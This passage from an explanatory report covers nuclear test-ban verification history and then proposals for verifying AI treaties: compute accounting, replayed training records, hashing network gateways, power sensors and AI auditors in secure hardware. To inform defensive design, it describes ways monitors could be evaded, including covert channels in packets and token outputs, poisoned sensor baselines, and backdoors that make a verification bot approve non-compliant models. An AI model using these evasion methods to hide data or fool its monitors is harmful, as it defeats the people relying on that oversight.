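This design also settles the old dispute over inspections, at least on paper. Any member state can request one, using data from the network or from its own satellites and sensors. A council of 51 states then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote in favour, so a signal can't start an inspection automatically and no country can block one alone. But a suspected state could still avoid inspection if enough friendly council members abstained, because an abstention counts the same as a vote against. The treaty is not in force, so nobody knows how the council would behave.

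States will sometimes let an international body judge compliance, as they do with the IAEA. But most IAEA inspections concern countries without nuclear weapons, and Jacobson and Stein note that the agency's founders did not design its controls for the nuclear powers. So the nuclear powers were letting the IAEA judge other countries' compliance more than their own.

A wider count gives similar results. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties checked each other directly in 58 of 61 cases. International bodies ran only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms, but nine of the 13 that dealt with challenges to a state's compliance. The numbers are small, and they show who inspects rather than who decides whether a violation has occurred. Even so, they suggest that states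 find an outsider most useful when one state is close to accusing another.

Measurement and judgment are less separate than they appear in the treaty. A seismic magnitude depends on which stations analysts include and which formula they apply, and scientists disagreed over these same choices in 1959. States have already agreed on dozens of such choices before a reading appears in the bulletin issued in Vienna. They kept the final decision about guilt, but they had to give up the freedom to change formulas when they disliked a result. An agreement on AI would need a similar bargain over how to measure, regardless of who judged violations.

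### Whether politics came first

The history offers a good deal of support for the sceptical view that the instruments made little difference. On this view, governments accept a monitor once they want an agreement and find fault with it when they do not.

In September 1961 the American and British leaders proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side would verify with its own instruments. The Soviet Union, which was in the middle of a series of tests, refused. In November it proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, also verified by each side's own instruments, with a separate pause in underground testing. The West refused, partly because it wanted to be free to resume its own tests. The instruments had not changed between the two proposals. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the same three environments and left each side to check compliance using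 its own instruments.

The United States behaved similarly in 1979. It proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and the United States decided its export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment. In the uranium deal, both governments wanted the sale enough to start without permanent flow monitors. Russia began delivering fuel in 1995, about four years before the first of these monitors were working.

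Even in 1958, motives mattered as much as data. National Security Archive documents show that public opinion, pressure from allies and fear that more countries would get the bomb all shaped the American position. At the Conference of Experts, the Soviets accepted flights to collect air samples, 15 to 20 staffed stations on Soviet soil, and inspection in principle. Scoville considered these political concessions and took them as evidence that Moscow wanted an agreement and had no plan to cheat. Moscow had also pressed for a network that could detect 1-kiloton explosions, which would have been odd if it intended to hide them.

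Political interest is only part of the explanation. In 1963 the leaders wanted a treaty but still left out underground tests, the one kind they could not agree how to monitor. Technical doubt could also damage talks that were going fairly well. Wadsworth later wrote that the negotiations never completely recovered from the new seismic data of 1959. The private stations of 1986 began while the US government opposed a test ban, so technical cooperation came before political agreement, at least on the American side.

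The Group of Scientific Experts is the best test of the two explanations, because its work and the political decision happened at different times. The group had been meeting for 18 years, and had completed two worldwide trials, before governments began to negotiate the treaty in 1994. Its success clearly did not bring about the talks, which could not begin until the Cold War had ended and the nuclear powers had stopped testing or were preparing to stop. Once they began, though, the negotiators could use a tested design and work with many of the people who had built it, and they finished in less than three years. In 1958, the negotiators' governments also had some interest in a ban, but the network they proposed had not been built, and they had designed it using data from a single underground explosion.

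## Monitoring the computers that train and run AI

The test-ban treaties limited explosions, which seismometers could measure from a distance. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on measuring compute, the processing work done by AI chips, which engineers usually count in arithmetic operations. A training run is the long calculation that creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is using a finished model, for example to answer questions or write software.

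If two rival states agreed to declare every training run that uses more than 10^25 operations, each would want better evidence than the figures the other's developers report. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models exceed the same threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

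A training run of 10^25 operations takes many chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would need 29 days.

### Accounting for every chip

The monitoring party first has to know how many chips the host has. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make them and a hidden building may be hard to find. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023, so a shared register could plausibly list every chip from the day it was made.

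Some later checks could happen remotely. A server at a known location sends a chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But a host that extracted a chip's secret key could answer the challenge from another machine while the real chip worked elsewhere.

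Once the monitoring party has a list of the host's chips, the host has to show what those chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. If work that was declared and lawful took up nearly all the chips' time, too little time was left for a forbidden run. Over 100 days, 10,000 chips at the H100's rate could do about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The host would have to account for 71 per cent of that capacity to rule out an undeclared run of 10^25 operations. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for 97 per cent, because the same run would take up a smaller share of the chips' time.

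The host could cheat by exaggerating how long its lawful work took. If it logs a seven-day job as taking ten days, it has three days to use the chips for something else. To catch this, the monitoring party needs a good estimate of how fast each job should run on the host's machines and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems.

### Re-running a random sample

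The host will not hand over its full logs, which contain its models, code and customers' data, but it can send hashes of them. During training, software regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and notes which data it has used since the last snapshot. The host hashes each record and immediately sends the hash to the monitoring party, committing itself to the record's contents.

Later the two sides pick some of the hashes at random. The host supplies the records for those hashes to a secure computer that both sides trust. The computer starts from one snapshot, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether it arrives at the next snapshot. Like an information barrier, it reports only whether the snapshots match.

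*OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, describes replay as more direct evidence than tests of the finished model, because those tests cannot show that the developer followed the declared process. The trusted computer can be much smaller than the cluster it checks. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) re-runs only selected parts of a calculation, such as a few layers of a model over a few training steps.

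If a share c of the records is false and the parties check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − c)^k.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The total number of records does not matter, so a large data centre may need no more checks than a small one. In the example with 100,000 chips, a forbidden run would take up at least 2.9 per cent of the capacity. If the host disguised the run as other work of the same size, about 100 checks would probably expose it.

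The formula assumes that re-running a false record always reveals that it is false. If re-running works only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of detecting a false record, and the parties need about 600 checks to get back to 95 per cent. They also have to choose the records after the host has sent its hashes, by a method neither side can steer. Otherwise the host could prepare accurate records for the checks it expects.

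Even a perfect match shows only that the recorded calculation took place. A host could split a forbidden run into pieces that each fall below the threshold. In Ansari's example, a developer could in theory have reported the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate runs of 10^22. One defence is to require every run to start either from random weights, generated by an agreed method, or from a snapshot already in the log. The last snapshot of one piece would then be the first of the next, and the parties could add the pieces together.

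Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted computer, but *OVIG* reports that they still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

### Six layers of evidence

Logs and samples are useful only if the host cannot keep some of its work out of the logs. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. They think any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

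| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed reports of which programs ran | Untrusted suppliers, and owners who can attack the chip |
| Network taps | Hashes or copies of the data that machines exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Needs a trusted computer to check declared work |
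| Whistleblowers | Reports from the host's own staff | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Satellite images, intercepted messages and spies | Hard for other countries to check |

The last three need no new technology and could begin soon. They work better against large projects than small ones because large projects need many staff. The first three could give more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around them until engineers have made much more progress. These technical layers may also be less independent than they look, since a host that can secretly enter and rewire its own data centre may defeat both the taps and the sensors.

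### Chips that report on themselves

The first layer relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run programs privately and can prove which programs they ran. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the chip checks the signature on its control software and can then sign a report that another processor verifies. A host might use such reports to show that its chips ran only declared programs, without revealing the data.

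Companies already sell this technology to cloud customers who want to keep their data private on rented machines. Under a treaty, by contrast, the chip's owner would have a motive to attack it. Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the H100's features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. A series of attacks broke Intel's earlier version, SGX, even in ordinary use. Ansari also reports that the first versions for AI chips could not cover the many chips that work together in a large training run, though Nvidia had said it planned to extend them.

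Another obstacle is that hardware attestation, the chip's signed report about itself, requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. If American data centres use American chips, China would be relying on an American company's keys to learn what those data centres did. *OVIG* calls hardware attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary".

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, move the checking into a separate processor that shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all the data that pass in or out. The processor can count operations, record hashes of the training data and produce evidence that the chip did not do certain work. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its keys, much as Sandia's seismic package did, and it can also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers recommend open-source circuits that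 anyone can inspect.

FlexHEGs still exist only as designs, though Ansari classes them as technically plausible. Nobody has published how much they would slow the chips down. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Building similar functions into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough data centres had the chips.

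The enclosures may need only to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than prevent it. A state laboratory can open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but Ansari argues that no state could do this to thousands of chips, and that inspectors could look for traces of the attack. A flaw planted at the factory would be more dangerous because every chip would have it.

### A gateway with no shared processor

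*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed recent design, which does not require a chip that both sides trust. A gateway on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world hashes all traffic and sends only the hashes to the monitoring party. That party can later ask the host to show that its declared work explains the traffic.

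The gateway has to stop the host from sending out results hidden in network traffic. Every packet carries labels, such as port numbers and sequence numbers, and a host could hide a message in them. The gateway therefore overwrites these labels. The paper traces this approach to Simmons's work on hidden channels. Some of the new labels must be random for security reasons, and whoever chose them could encode a message in them. So each side supplies a device that generates numbers. Both devices commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

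Each side can check the other's equipment with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends some of the light in an optical fibre down a second path. The host uses one to copy the hashes on their way to the monitoring party, recalculates them and confirms that nothing else is leaving. The monitoring party uses another to confirm that the host's equipment has not altered the hashes. Like the split-supply design for warheads, this design gives each side control of part of the device, but it also lets each side watch the other's part at work.

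Monitoring a data centre at its boundary is relatively cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the site. A gateway at the boundary makes it hard to get a secret model out, but it does not stop the host from training one. A host that wanted the model for AI research could run it inside the same building and send out only occasional short answers. To detect that, the monitoring party would also need taps between the chips, where there is much more traffic, or sensors that show how hard the chips are working.

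The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Someone would have to make sure that nobody carried out a hard drive or sent data through radio waves, the power line or heat. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to physical monitoring, which could mean foreign guards or cameras in one of the host's most valuable buildings.

### What engineers have built and measured

The best measurements so far come from power sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to record the current drawn by a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, over 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program learned what the current looked like during idling and inference, with no examples of training, and then flagged anything different.

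The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson disguised them in five ways. In one test, the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The program detected all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This was a considerable advance. An earlier classifier that Ansari describes identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against attempts to disguise training. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

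One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held for every chip, a cluster of 10,000 would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. As with seismic alarms, the base rate matters, because nearly all the work in a compliant data centre is lawful. The parties could greatly reduce the number of false alarms by acting only when many chips triggered alarms together for hours, since a run of 10^25 operations would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. This would filter out random errors, but not errors caused by a software update that changed the current in every chip at once.

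Kimpson also found that the operator can defeat the method by secretly training a model while the program is learning what lawful work looks like. The program will then treat training as normal. It may miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work, so the monitoring party would see nothing wrong. That party would therefore have to control what the chips did during the initial recording, and repeat the recording whenever the host changed its hardware or lawful software.

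Other projects are at an earlier stage. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site, run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the monitoring of racks of H100s. The attackers have authority over the test plan and publish both failures and successes, which should make the results more credible than a developer's own demonstration. Amodo gives no results from either project.

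The gateway is still only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a typical data-centre link. They expect purpose-built hardware to reach full speed, since other engineers have built devices that rewrite traffic that fast. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but acknowledge that the design still needs testing, including by people trying to break it.

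Until such tools are ready, states would have to rely on cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as frequent inspections, can often substitute for missing technology. In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could check that they stayed off. On this view, better monitors would mainly allow data centres to resume lawful work.

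### When honest work looks like cheating

A re-run may fail to match an honest record because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 101. AI chips do many additions at once, and the order of those additions can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the machine handles together. In training, each step builds on the last, so tiny differences can grow.

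With hundreds of checks, even rare mismatches become a nuisance. If one honest record in 1,000 failed to match, an audit of 300 records would produce at least one false alarm about 26 per cent of the time. The parties could allow small differences, but that would give a cheat room to hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that with current methods a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

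200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate is a worst case, in which every chip is doing inference and the host controls all the outputs. Still, a tolerance meant to prevent false alarms could undo much of what the gateway achieves.

Making the calculations exactly repeatable would solve both problems. According to Cankaya and colleagues, inference already gives identical results on many systems if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large model's results repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. A treaty could require hosts to use such software and record every setting. The verifying computer would also need identical chips, or a program that imitates them exactly, for as long as the records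 might be checked.

Lawful work can also produce the same sensor readings as a violation. Climate models, molecular simulations and financial calculations all keep chips busy for long periods, and Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish them from AI training. A training run below the threshold is also lawful, but at any given moment it may look exactly like part of a larger one. A sensor's alarm is therefore best used as the Americans in Sinai used theirs, to decide where to look. The host could respond to an alarm by producing the record for that period and having the trusted computer re-run the recorded work.

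Missing records are hard to judge because chips in a large cluster fail often. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta that suggest about one unexpected failure for every 50,000 hours a chip runs, or 96 a day among 200,000 chips. A host could send a few hidden bits by faking a failure to cut off a message at a chosen point, but at the normal failure rate this would leak only about 1,200 bits a day. The greater risk is that a host blames failures for long gaps in its logs. The parties could agree on a normal failure rate in advance and treat a higher one as a reason for an inspection.

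### What a compute threshold misses

Everything so far applies only to chips the monitoring party knows about. A host could keep some off the register, buy them through other countries or make them in its own plants. Ansari warns that tracking depends on there being few advanced chip factories, and that China is investing heavily to make its own chips. Large sites use a lot of power and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect, but a threshold of 10^25 operations does not require a large site. At the H100's rate, 1,000 hidden chips would reach that threshold in less than ten months, though they would need nearly eight years to reach a threshold of 10^26.

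A host could also spread a run over many small sites. Chips in a normal training run exchange data constantly, but newer methods let groups of chips work alone for long periods and then combine their results. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the groups combined results only once every 38 minutes. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari cites researchers who think it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the largest ones.

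Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The connections would carry enough data for a model's written answers but too little for efficient training. Better distributed training methods that need far less communication would weaken this limit. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty might have to cover fairly small data centres, including those with about 5,000 chips.

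The most serious difficulty is that the compute needed to produce a dangerous model keeps falling. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced what AI could do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

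In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that monitors covered every cluster big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also guessed that new training methods in 2026 had cut the compute needed to about a third. If it fell that much every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^25 two years later.

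Lowering the threshold to keep up would subject more lawful work to monitoring and require the monitoring party to find smaller hidden clusters. At 10^26 operations, it has to find groups of about 10,000 chips that could finish a run in less than ten months, and at 10^25 it has to find groups of 1,000. A treaty could adjust its threshold regularly, but each time the parties would have to renegotiate how intrusive the monitoring should be.

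A developer can also make a model more capable without another large training run. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. The rule would require the host to declare the large model, but perhaps not the small one, even if their abilities were similar. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem can also improve its results, and a rule about training would not count that compute.

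These gaps have led some developers to look for a limit tied more closely to what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Two models with the same loss would count as roughly equal, however much compute each had used. Kaplan, whose article responds to this proposal, notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss is also harder for a rival to check than a count of chips, because someone would have to run the host's secret model on agreed text and both sides would have to trust the result.

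## How an AI model could act as the inspector

Logs, hashes and re-runs can show which program a data centre ran, but not what the program was for. Suppose a treaty bans training a model to break into computer networks. Two training runs could use the same chips for the same number of days and leave equally accurate logs, while one rewarded the model for repairing software and the other for breaking in. To tell them apart, someone has to read and understand the code and training data. The host won't let a rival's experts do that, because the files contain its most valuable methods. An AI inspector would read them instead and report only a finding in a form both sides had agreed on.

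Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI inspector could screen a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, check training data against limits on AI-written text, or read a model's conversations for signs of banned research. Reviewing code on large clusters might also expose work done elsewhere. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models of 2024, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. A secret laboratory could do research on that scale unnoticed. But to use its discoveries in a large training run, it would probably need a large cluster that inspectors would know about. The AI inspector could then detect an unfamiliar method in the code.

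According to *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), existing programs that check AI systems against regulations mostly read documents and logs, and none yet examines these together with the models and datasets themselves.

### Four things to agree on

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google proposed the basic design in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). They argue that an AI model could replace a trusted third party, and they call this arrangement a trusted capable model environment. Before either side hands over a secret, both agree on the model, its instructions, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. In the simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They choose a model, instruct it to compare their two figures, and allow only whole numbers as inputs and only the words "first" and "second"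 as outputs.

Cryptographers solved that problem decades ago with exact methods. A model becomes useful when nobody can write the question as a formula. In another example, a company promises to protect its customers' data. The company and its regulator agree on a model and an instruction to answer "YES" only if the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model can read the company's code and database but cannot change them. It can answer only "YES" or "NO", and the system notifies both sides of a "YES".

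To act as the inspector, a model must retain nothing it reads, or a later question could reveal an earlier secret. Data must flow only along agreed paths, and both sides must be able to check that it does. The model must also be good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine hardware much like an information barrier for warheads, with the model built into a chip that the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip would sit inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and its memory would empty when the power goes off. Until that exists, they would use trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of existing chips. The H100's version cannot guarantee that the model retains nothing, so operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again.

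How well a model performs depends on the kind of question. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, checked whether colourings of 1,000 random networks obeyed a simple rule, and was right only 35 per cent of the time. It more often wrote a correct program to do the checking. Today's models are far stronger, but an ordinary program is still the safer way to check an exact rule.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built the first working version, using small models on an H100 and an Intel processor with their security features switched on. In one test, the models had to answer questions about a document without revealing certain names and other details. Without further protection, two of the three models revealed the secrets every time they were asked hostile questions. The sealed hardware worked, but the secrets leaked through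 the models' answers. Extra training, plus another model that checked and rewrote the answers, reduced the leaks to between 1 and 3 per cent. Restricting the model to a short list of permitted outputs, such as yes or no, is stricter because it prevents the model from reciting the document.

### One inspection, from question to signed answer

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, turned the idea into a full procedure. An AI auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment. The host's program supplies files to it, and the monitoring party's own AI model sends it questions. An inspection for the ban on network break-ins might go like this:

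1. The host hashes every file in its training codebase, lists the hashes, and signs a hash of the list. It also signs a ticket that sets limits, such as 40 questions and 50 requests for files per question.
2. The auditor starts up and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a report containing the hash of the auditor's software, which both sides compare with the published version.
3. The monitoring party's model breaks the treaty rule into true-or-false questions. It signs and sends the first one: "Does the training code reward the model for gaining unauthorised access to a computer?"
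4. The auditor searches the codebase for "reward" and reads the most promising files. If a file does not match its hash on the list, the inspection stops. The auditor and the host's program each keep a running hash of every request and reply, chained like the entries in a warhead passport: H_i = hash(H_(i−1), q_i, a_i), where q_i is a request and a_i the reply.
5. The auditor finds a file that awards a point whenever the model logs in to a test server with a stolen password. It concludes "true". A filter blocks anything except "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
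6. The host countersigns the answer and the running hash. The auditor adds its own signature and the question, and sends the result to the monitoring party.

The monitoring party has learned one word and can show that it came from the agreed software reading a fixed set of files. This does not yet prove a violation, because the host may have been testing its own defences. The monitoring party might next ask whether any training run since the treaty took effect used that file. At the end, the auditor produces a full report of its reasoning, encrypted so that only the host can open it. The host can release the report to contest the finding.

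The host sees each answer before countersigning it, so it could refuse to sign a damaging one. A treaty would have to entitle the monitoring party to take further steps after a refusal, as it would after a gap in a seismic station's data. The host could also show the auditor a clean codebase and train with another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes tying each audit to the hash of the code as a remedy. If the chips that later run the training report the same hash, they ran the code that the auditor read.

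### Accuracy and cost

Rowstron tested the system on 21 public research codebases, treating them as secret. For each one, the monitoring party's model had to answer five broad questions by sending the auditor many narrower ones. Two of the broad questions were whether the code implemented the system described in an accompanying research paper, and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results.

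With the right papers, 37 of the 42 answers to these two questions were "yes". Rowstron checked the other five and thought they were correct too. With papers chosen at random from the other projects, all 42 answers were "no". The system could therefore tell a matching codebase from an unrelated one, but this is easier than finding a treaty violation, which might be a few lines in an otherwise lawful program. The project also included a harder test by accident. Rowstron's draft paper described limits on the number of questions before anyone had added them to the code, and the auditor detected that they were missing.

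The remaining three questions were about the code alone, such as whether it seemed complete and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the papers should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thought these were mostly borderline cases. A coding assistant with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the original 63 answers, and with none of the 42 about the papers. In one case, the auditor had judged a codebase complete, but according to the assistant its source files contained no working logic. The assistant's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it used the same Gemini model as the auditor and had access to the auditor's verdicts.

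An audit took 20 to 85 minutes and involved 204 to 1,046 requests to the host's files. The AI model accounted for at least 96 per cent of the time, so faster models would shorten inspections almost in proportion. At current speed, an inspector could review a codebase of this size every day.

Rowstron's processor had no suitable secure area, so the test only simulated one. The auditor also sent the files it read to Google's model over the internet. A Chinese host would be unlikely to accept that, and an American host would object just as strongly to a Chinese company's model. The alternative is to run an openly available model entirely inside the secure area, as Duddu and He did, but the models they used had only 7 to 9 billion weights.

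### What 80 bits can carry

Like the lights on an information barrier, one-word answers can leak secrets. If the monitoring party can ask K questions and each has A possible answers, the answers reveal at most

K × log₂ A

bits of information. With 40 questions and four possible answers, the limit is 40 × 2 = 80 bits per session. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a dishonest questioner uses all four words as a code. A questioner might ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then ask about the next bit, and so on.

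At that rate nobody could extract a model's weights, which fill trillions of bits. One session is too short to extract a 256-bit key, but four sessions would in principle be enough, so a treaty would also have to limit the total leak across sessions. The limit may be too tight for a thorough inspection. Seven of the 21 audits took more than 40 questions to cover all five topics, and the longest took 54, which raises the maximum leak to 108 bits.

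A count of bits does not measure their value. A single "true" could tell a rival that the host has adopted a particular training method, which might be worth more than the other 79 bits together. Rowstron suggests that the host could approve each question in advance, and proposes a fixed response time, such as 20 minutes, to stop leaks through timing. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours.

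The host may want its own record of everything that left. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that releases data only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a tamper-evident log that the data's owner can read. CORDE slowed AI agents by only about 0.4 per cent in a test with many calls to outside services. The log exposes a leak but does not prevent it. The designers assume that the operator will avoid doing anything users could detect, but a rival state might accept being caught once to get an important secret.

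### Checking that the agreed model ran

Both sides also need evidence that the answer came from the agreed model and not from a substitute that finds every host innocent. In Duddu and He's system, the secure hardware hashes the model's weights once, which takes about a minute. It then signs a statement linking the model, its instructions, the input and the answer, which adds roughly 0.1 per cent to the running time. The parties still have to trust the company that made the chip.

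Another method relies on rivalry instead of that trust. Two parties run the same calculation, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where the calculations differ. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for AI models. Each party first commits to a record of all its intermediate values, with a hash at every step that covers everything before it.

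Suppose the calculation has 16 steps, and the parties agree on the input but not on step 16. The referee compares their records at step 8. They match, so the first difference comes later. The records differ at steps 12 and 10 but match at step 9, so the parties first disagree at step 10. The referee repeats that step and rejects the party that got it wrong. Each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, so a calculation with a billion steps needs only about 30 comparisons.

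The referee can be a small computer, and it accepts the correct result as long as at least one party is honest. This condition suits rivals because a monitoring party has no reason to help the host hide a violation.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that also covers training. The system finds the disputed training step, then the disputed operation within that step, such as a single multiplication of two tables of numbers. If the parties save 20 snapshots at each stage of the search, they have to repeat less than 6 per cent of the training to settle a dispute. Their results must be identical to the last bit, so the software makes every chip add numbers in the same order. This slowed a model with 1 billion weights by about 60 per cent. Running everything twice adds more computation, but the total is still less than ten times that of the original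 calculation. A full cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original.

The method's drawback for inspections is that both parties need the input, which here is the host's secret code. Each side could put a computer in the host's building, with only the result allowed out. But the host would then have to certify its rival's machine, a problem warhead inspectors have struggled with for decades. The method is better suited to checking how the inspector was trained. If the two sides train it on data they both hold, each can repeat the training and a referee can settle any difference.

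### A jointly built evaluations bot

Reading code may not show what a finished model can do. A proper test can involve many experiments and some further training to bring out hidden abilities, and the tester needs direct access to the weights to do this. Few governments would give that access to people working for a rival. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides could instead build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to carry out the whole procedure and report only a non-sensitive result. The host might give the bot a weakened model, so the hash of the tested weights would have to match the hash of the weights in use.

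In 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated secret work of this kind by AI systems as moderately feasible within one to four years, that is, by late 2028 at the latest. They warned that models would first have to become harder to trick into breaking their rules.

Building the bot together lets each side examine the other's work, but it also lets either side sabotage the bot. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a rival could insert "verification backdoors" that let it feign compliance. For example, it could slip in training data that teaches the bot to approve any model whose files contain a certain phrase. Repeating the training would not expose the backdoor, because the same data would produce it again. The two sides would have to find it in the data or in the bot's behaviour.

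### What zero-knowledge proofs can cover

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal nothing beyond the finding itself. In principle, a host could use one to show that it followed an exact rule, such as that none of its training files appears on a banned list. If the rule needs an AI model's judgement and both sides have that model, its answer could be proved too, because it is the result of an ordinary calculation. But proving a model's answers is slow. Anchuri and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and an inspection might involve hundreds of answers.

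Some rules depend on a source that nobody can write down as a calculation, such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for all such checks, even if the verifier is allowed much more time than the original calculation took.

Their proof uses an enormous table of random bits with one row for every possible secret. The host claims to know a row that contains only zeros. Anyone can look up a bit, but only by naming its row. Suppose the host could convince the verifier without the verifier looking up that row. Then a cheat could pick any row, pretend it was all zeros and send the same messages, and the verifier would accept a false claim. A reliable verifier therefore has to look up the row, which means learning the secret. Similarly, a monitoring party that wanted to ask its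 own expert whether some code broke the rule would have to show the expert the code.

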